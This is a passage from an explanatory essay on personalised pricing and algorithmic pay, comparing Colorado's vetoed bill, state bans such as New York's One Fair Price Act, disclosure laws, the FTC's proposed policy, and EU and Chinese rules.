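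An employer could still have based pay on seniority, or on data directly related to the tasks it hired the person to do, including their performance. But it would have had to explain in plain language what data it used and how. Workers could also have asked for this information and challenged errors.

The exception for performance might have left a large gap in the ban. If a platform offered a driver £12 because they had accepted low offers before, it could argue that an acceptance rate measures performance. The bill allowed the attorney general to write rules, which could have settled whether it does.

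Business groups opposed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026) warned that it would catch ordinary tools for setting pay and prices. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 2 June. Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) reports his objection that the bill covered any technology that "incidentally influences a price or wage amount" and would punish lower prices as well as higher ones. The privacy group EPIC replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill exempted a long list of discounts.

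EPIC is right about the discounts, which included student rates, loyalty schemes and offers to keep a customer from leaving. The bill also applied only when the technology was more than an "incidental factor" in the price or wage. The charge that the bill was too broad is more convincing for pay, where the exceptions were much narrower. A hospital that used software to predict which nurses might resign, and raised their pay to keep them, would probably have broken the law. But nurses who seemed unlikely to leave would have got no raise, which is personalised pay as Dubal describes it.

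Colorado did pass a separate law on automated decision-making, SB26-189, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights' *2026 Colorado Legislative Session Final Outcomes for Employers* (2026). In 2025, legislators in California, Georgia and Illinois introduced bills on the use of AI in pay decisions, and New York and Maryland had bills for 2026. None had passed when the CHRO Association's *States Throw Spotlight on Use of AI for Compensation Decisions* reviewed them. California's legislature passed a broader "No Robo Bosses Act" in September 2025, but the governor vetoed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*.

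Other governments have focused on platform work. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that affect their earnings and the main factors those systems use. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization's annual conference adopted a convention on platform work, which will bind only the countries that ratify it. In *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), Privacy International welcomes the convention's rules on automated systems but finds some of the wording vague.

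In most other jobs, pay doesn't come from a single model. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes how data from time clocks, scheduling software and monitoring tools feed into payroll, where fixed rules may deduct a break or cancel a bonus. It recommends that states require a record of each such change, including the data behind it, the rule the system applied and who approved the change. If a scheduling tool marks a nurse as unreliable and payroll then cancels her bonus, her payslip will show only that the bonus is missing.

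## How existing laws define the harm

Colorado's vetoed bill treated the use of personal data as wrong in itself. Some consumer pricing laws do the same, while others define the wrong as secrecy, unfair injury or unequal terms. Each definition implies a baseline and usually a comparator, though lawmakers rarely state them.

| The wrong | Main examples | Implied baseline | Implied comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
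| Using personal data | New York's One Fair Price Act; laws in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey | The price offered openly to the public | Anyone buying the same thing |
| Secrecy | New York's 2025 disclosure law; EU consumer law | What the customer would have done if they had known | None |
| Unfair injury | The FTC's three-part test | What the customer would have paid if they could have avoided the personal price | Anyone shopping at the same place and time |
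| Unequal terms | EU competition law; Chinese law | The terms that others received | Customers in an equivalent position |

### Bans on using personal data

New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on 4 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* reports that the bill had not reached Governor Kathy Hochul by 2 September. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, gives 31 December as her deadline. She could sign it on condition that legislators amend it in 2027, so its terms may change.

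The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), as passed, bars firms from using an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. It defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device, which is much broader than the names and email addresses that Delta's critics suspected the airline meant by the term. Firms may still use a location the customer knowingly shares if they use it to calculate the length of a trip or measure local supply and demand.

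The bill's baseline is the "reference price", the full amount that the public has to pay, including compulsory fees. The firm must have openly offered this price for a reasonably long and recent period. A crossed-out "original" price that nobody paid would not qualify. As with the new-customer price in the UK's insurance renewal rule, the firm offers the reference price to real people, so a regulator doesn't have to model it.

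A firm may still give a customer a discount from the reference price for joining a loyalty scheme, for identifying themselves as a member of a broad class such as seniors, veterans or teachers, or for their past purchases from the firm. The firm must offer the discount to everyone who qualifies and disclose the basis for it. It may not combine purchase records with other personal data, such as browsing history or income.

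The headphone shop could therefore no longer charge $80 to someone on a work computer and $40 to someone arriving from a coupon site. But it could list the headphones at $80 and publish a coupon for $40 off on the coupon site, because anyone could use it. It could also offer half price to returning customers who had bought only during sales. The shop would keep much of its price gap, but the visitor on the work computer could find out how to get the lower price.

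The bill has no general exception for differences in cost. If visitors on work computers return more headphones, the shop can't charge them extra to cover the returns, although it could give a discount to past customers who rarely return things. Insurers are exempt, as are prices based on a credit report and prices that the law requires or expressly authorises. A random price test might break the rule if the software used each shopper's account number to keep them in the same price group, since an account number is personal data.

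Three other states enacted narrower bans in 2026, which Greenberg Traurig compares with New York's bill.

| | New York | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales covered | Most consumer goods and services | Untaxed food from large shops and delivery services | Retail sellers and delivery services | Groceries, including household and pet products |
| What the firm may not do | Offer different prices based on personal data | Set a higher price for one consumer | Set a customised price for a consumer or group | Vary the price between consumers or groups |
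| Cost differences | Allowed only in special cases | Allowed | Allowed if justifiable | Allowed if reasonable, with at most one price change every 24 hours |
| Start date | 180 days after becoming law | 1 October 2026 | 1 July 2027 | 1 August 2027 |

All four states allow loyalty discounts, though New York and New Jersey attach more conditions. New Jersey, for example, requires a firm to publish the eligibility criteria for a discount and offer it to everyone who meets them. Maryland and Connecticut also exempt offers meant to keep a customer from leaving, so people who threaten to leave may still pay less than people who don't.

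Maryland's ban is the easiest to avoid. Legislators removed the words "group of consumers" from one of its prohibitions, so a supermarket could argue that charging more to everyone who lives far from a rival isn't setting a price for one person. The ban also covers only higher prices, so a supermarket could leave its regular customers out of a promotion, as the FTC's hypothetical pharmacy does, and say they are paying the ordinary price.

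California hasn't joined these states. Its 2025 law addresses collusion between sellers by restricting pricing tools that use competitors' data. In June 2026 its legislature was still considering proposals on personal prices, according to Wilson Sonsini.

### Penalties bring the baseline back

In New York, the attorney general could seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. If a court counted every personalised price as a violation, a thousand of them could cost a firm almost $20 million. Maryland's law is more lenient. Officials must first give the firm 45 days to fix the problem, and the case ends if it does. A supermarket there could personalise its prices until officials notified it, then stop within 45 days and pay no penalty. Customers can't sue under the Maryland law, and New York's legislators removed customers' right to sue from their bill during negotiations.

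A regulator can prove a violation of these bans by showing what data the firm used and that prices differed. It doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. But New York's courts would also have to order restitution and damages "where appropriate", and they need a baseline price to calculate those. Suppose the baseline is $60, and a shop uses browsing data to charge one customer $80 and another $40. Both prices break the rule, but only the first customer has a loss to recover, of $20.

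New Jersey has the same two stages. The attorney general can recover customers' actual losses, and courts can triple damages under the state's Consumer Fraud Act. A shopper who sues under that act must prove an "ascertainable loss", so they must show what they would otherwise have paid.

### Would customers lose their discounts?

Businesses' main objection to these bans is that sellers often use personal data to lower prices. The Business Council of New York State (2026), a lobby group, describes a shopper who puts a winter coat in an online basket and leaves without buying it. The shop later emails the shopper that the price has dropped and offers them another 10% off. The group argued that an earlier version of New York's bill would have made this offer illegal.

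The final version probably would too, because leaving something in a basket is browsing, not a purchase. The shop could still email the shopper about a sale open to everyone, since the bill protects such advertising. The bill's sponsor argues that common discounts survive as long as firms offer them fairly and on clearly disclosed criteria (New York State Senate, 2026). That is true of student rates and loyalty cards, but the Business Council is right that some discounts would disappear.

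Whether the shopper loses depends on what the shop does instead of setting personal prices. Suppose the coat costs $200, and the shopper would have got a personal price of $180. If the shop keeps charging everyone $200, the shopper pays $20 more or goes without. If it cuts the price to $190 for everyone, the shopper pays $10 more, but customers who would have paid the full price save $10.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, argued for the ban in a statement quoted by Loeb & Loeb (2026), saying that shoppers would be able to trust that their price was fair and not "dictated by their web browsing history, income, race, or zip code". Shoppers could be more confident that others were paying the same price, but not necessarily that the price was fair, because a firm can set the reference price as high as it likes, provided that it really offers that price to the public.

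A ban could raise prices if competing firms were using personal data to win each other's customers, as the apps Alpha and Beta did. At ZipRecruiter, by contrast, customers as a group did better at the optimal uniform price than at personalized prices. A ban seems easiest to defend where customers have few alternatives, but all four states define its scope by product or type of seller, not by how much competition the seller faces.

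The strongest argument for a ban is that violations are easier to prove. An investigator would need a model of demand to find out whether the coat shop's customers lost money overall, but could check whether the shop used their browsing history by inspecting the software's inputs. New York's bill also bans collecting or sharing personal data to set individual prices, so the attorney general could act before anyone had paid one.

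### Telling customers that a price is personal

New York has a disclosure law, which the One Fair Price Act would replace. Since 10 November 2025, a firm that sets a price with an algorithm and a customer's personal data has had to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". If a firm breaks this rule, the attorney general must first order it to stop. If the firm continues, a court can forbid the practice without proof that anyone was injured, and can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, argued that the notice violated retailers' right to free speech, but a federal judge dismissed its case in October 2025.

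The notice gives customers very little to act on. If the phone app charged Ana $20 and Dan $8, both would see the same notice. Neither could tell from it whether their price was high or low, or which data the firm had used.

Connecticut's version is more informative. From July 2027, many online sellers that its ban doesn't cover will have to display "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", or something similar, unless the price is discounted or a genuine market price. But an increase has to be measured from a starting price, which the seller partly controls. If the app's maker listed the app at $20 and sent personal discounts to everyone except Ana, it could argue that it hadn't increased anybody's price.

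Since May 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell customers before they buy if the price was personalised using automated decision-making. The rule doesn't cover ordinary dynamic pricing, and sellers don't have to explain how they set the price, what data they used or how much others pay. Tinder's commitments to the European Commission went further by requiring the company to tell people why they were getting a discount.

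These laws treat the missing information as the wrong, so the natural baseline is what the customer would have done with that information. A customer who would have gone to another shop and saved $20 has lost $20, while one who would have bought the same thing at the same price has lost nothing measurable. No comparison with other customers is necessary, and a firm can break the law even if everyone's personal price is the same.

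Some evidence suggests that brief notices make little difference. In a laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile, published by the OECD in 2021, notices did little to help participants recognise and understand personalised prices, and had no significant effect on what they bought. But people do care about personalised pricing when they understand it. In 2020 Anna Priester and colleagues found that customers thought prices based on individual information were less fair than prices set for broader groups.

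These findings are consistent if people mostly overlook the notice. Disclosure may still help journalists, regulators and researchers, who can use the notices to decide which firms to test. It helps customers only if they read the notice and can buy elsewhere.

The European Commission has been working on a Digital Fairness Act that may change the EU rules. Its 2025 consultation covered personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities, among other topics, and it had planned to propose the law in late 2026.

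### The FTC's test for unfair injury

The FTC cannot ban personalised pricing outright, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

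The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), published in August, explains how the agency would apply these conditions. Suppose a ride usually costs $20, but an app infers that a passenger has a medical emergency and charges $35 to take them to hospital. The FTC says the higher price may be a substantial injury, and that the passenger may be unable to avoid it because the company concealed how it set the fare. It also says companies could deliver any benefits of personalised pricing without hiding it.

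The agency doesn't define the price from which it would measure the injury, but it says that people reasonably expect the price they see to be the one offered to "any other consumer at the same place and time". That comparison suggests a loss of $15 for the passenger. Under the FTC's long-standing policy on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people may be substantial, so an extra 40 cents on a grocery item could be enough if millions of shoppers paid it.

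The FTC can separately challenge a practice as deceptive, but it must show that the firm misled reasonable customers about something likely to affect their decisions. In one of its examples, a customer thinks they are getting a discount for past purchases when the firm has raised the price because of their disposable income. The agency doesn't have to weigh the benefits to other customers in such a case.

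Most of the proposal concerns disclosure. Where people expect a single price, the firm should tell them that the price is personal, what it is based on and what types of data the firm used. Calling the price "specially selected" would not be enough, but the FTC thinks it would probably be enough to say, accurately, that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on their past purchases through the same account. Ana could then log out or stop using that account, though she might still pay $20.

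The FTC gives seven examples of prices that would raise concerns without adequate disclosure. They include charging more for:

- food delivery, when the customer probably can't leave home
- milk, when several children live in the household
- a hotel room, when the guest is travelling to a funeral
- a ride, when the passenger has no rival app installed
- a security camera, when court records show that the customer was recently the victim of a crime

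A notice would help some of these people much more than others. The passenger with no rival app can install one in a minute, but the mourner still has to attend the funeral, and someone in a medical emergency won't shop around. Their prices would remain exploitative by Valdman's test, which depends on whether the buyer can reasonably refuse. The FTC declined to take a position on whether a fully disclosed personal price can still be unfair, so it has left open the cases where disclosure helps buyers least.

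Relying on what people expect is also a problem because firms' own pricing could change those expectations. The FTC accepts that personalised pricing is normal in some markets, such as insurance and credit, where the price reflects the customer's risk. If supermarkets personalised their prices for long enough, shoppers might stop expecting everyone to pay the same, which would weaken the presumption against undisclosed personal prices.

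### Whose benefits count?

Gilman (2026), a former FTC official, argues against the FTC's proposal in *Fine Print for Every Price*. He says the agency can't presume injury when research shows that some customers gain and others lose. He cites the simulated cab rides in Prague, where personalised pricing left most riders better off than uniform pricing did.

This evidence is relevant because the third condition allows benefits to some consumers to offset injuries to others. But the result depends on how the agency adds up the benefits and injuries and on which baseline it uses. Riders' total surplus still fell, slightly compared with uniform pricing and by much more compared with the existing auction. On the auction comparison, Gilman replies that the auction was itself a form of personalised pricing, since drivers bid for each ride, though it didn't use riders' histories. The auction is therefore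 a good baseline for judging the use of personal data together with the platform's control over fares, but a poor one for judging the use of data alone.

The FTC's proposal says that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated. Gilman also rightly objects that none of the studies it cites reports this as a result. The claim is too general as well, since customers in Dubé and Misra's six-person example gained at first as the firm learned more.

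His objection to disclosure is less convincing. He argues that firms would have to prepare the information, and that customers who learn that a price is personal may behave differently, which could remove some of the benefits. But if a customer would refuse to buy after learning how a firm set the price, the information matters to them, and showing that it matters is part of what the FTC must prove in a deception case. The objection is stronger for people offered discounts. Many of the Dutch survey respondents disliked personal discounts too, so a notice might discourage some people from accepting a price that was good for them.

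The proposed statement wouldn't bind the courts. In each case, the FTC would still have to prove that the firm had broken an existing law.

### Equal terms in Europe and China

EU competition law comes closest to a direct ban on unequal prices. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty prohibits a dominant firm from applying "dissimilar conditions to equivalent transactions" if this puts some of its trading partners at a competitive disadvantage. The comparator is another customer in an equivalent transaction, and the harm is damage to the complainant's ability to compete.

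In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice considered a company that sold the same bananas to distributors from several countries at different prices. At one point Danish customers paid 2.38 times as much as Irish ones. The company said it charged what each national market would bear. The court rejected this, partly because the local distributors, not United Brands, took the risk of selling the fruit there. The case gives some support to the view that two otherwise equivalent sales remain equivalent even if one buyer is willing to pay more, although the court's reasoning was specific to wholesale supply.

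The article's last condition is the obstacle for most personalised prices. A shopper who pays $80 for headphones isn't competing with one who pays $40. ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, so one restaurant might complain that a rival had paid less to advertise a job. But the Court of Justice held in *MEO* (2018) that a price difference alone isn't enough and that authorities must look at all the circumstances, including the size of the charges. A restaurant that pays $499 a month when its rival pays $126 would probably struggle to show that the extra $373 affected their competition for diners. It would also have to show that ZipRecruiter was dominant.

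China's Personal Information Protection Law covers ordinary consumers. Article 24, in force since November 2021, bars firms that use automated decision-making from applying "unreasonable" differences in price or other terms to individuals. It applies even if the firm isn't dominant and the customer isn't competing with anyone. The law doesn't explain which differences are unreasonable.

Chinese competition guidelines from February 2021 are more specific, though they apply only to dominant platforms. Under them, customers are in the same position unless they differ in something that materially affects the transaction, such as its cost, its security or the customer's credit. Differences in their private information, purchase history, preferences or spending habits don't count. This comes very close to ruling out predicted willingness to pay as a material difference. The guidelines also allow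 temporary offers for new customers and random prices set under fair rules, so a platform could run something like Instacart's price tests if it assigned shoppers to prices fairly.

Since July 2024, another Chinese regulation has barred firms from charging consumers different prices under the same conditions without their knowledge. To show a violation, a customer would need evidence that someone else was charged a different price under the same conditions and that the firm hadn't told them.

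It can be easier to win a case on other grounds. In 2021 a court in Shaoxing heard a complaint from a high-level member of the travel site Ctrip, who had paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room that the hotel listed at about 1,378. The Chinese press called it a case about algorithms overcharging loyal customers, but the court treated it as fraud and awarded her three times the difference, plus a small refund. She could compare her price with the hotel's, and didn't need to prove that an algorithm had singled her out.

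### Airlines and the JetBlue lawsuit

The case for New York's ban, published by the State Senate, mentions "willingness to pay" software pioneered in the airline industry, but the ban probably couldn't apply to air fares. The federal Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stops states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court held that the Act prevented states from policing fare advertisements. Section 5 of the FTC Act also exempts airlines, leaving their unfair and deceptive practices to the Department of Transportation. The EU's duty to tell customers about personalised prices generally excludes passenger transport too.

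Passengers who suspect they were charged a personalised fare therefore have no obvious law under which to challenge the fare itself. A 2026 lawsuit against JetBlue instead challenges the collection of passengers' data, and its complaint concedes that personalised pricing is lawful.

A claim about data collection has a different baseline, in which the airline never took the data without permission. Suppose an airline secretly tracks two passengers on its website, then charges one $50 more than the standard fare and the other $50 less. Both would have the same complaint about the tracking. A third passenger who agreed to the tracking and paid $100 more would have no such complaint, despite losing the most. Any compensation would depend on the intrusion, and a court might never have to decide whether the fares were personalized.

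The FTC's October orders to Delta, United and JetBlue could establish that fact. Their questions include whether fares vary with personal data or loyalty-scheme membership. But the orders are part of a market study, which, as James explains, needs no specific law-enforcement purpose. If the answers show that an airline has been setting personal fares, the FTC can publish its findings, but the Department of Transportation or Congress would have to act on them.
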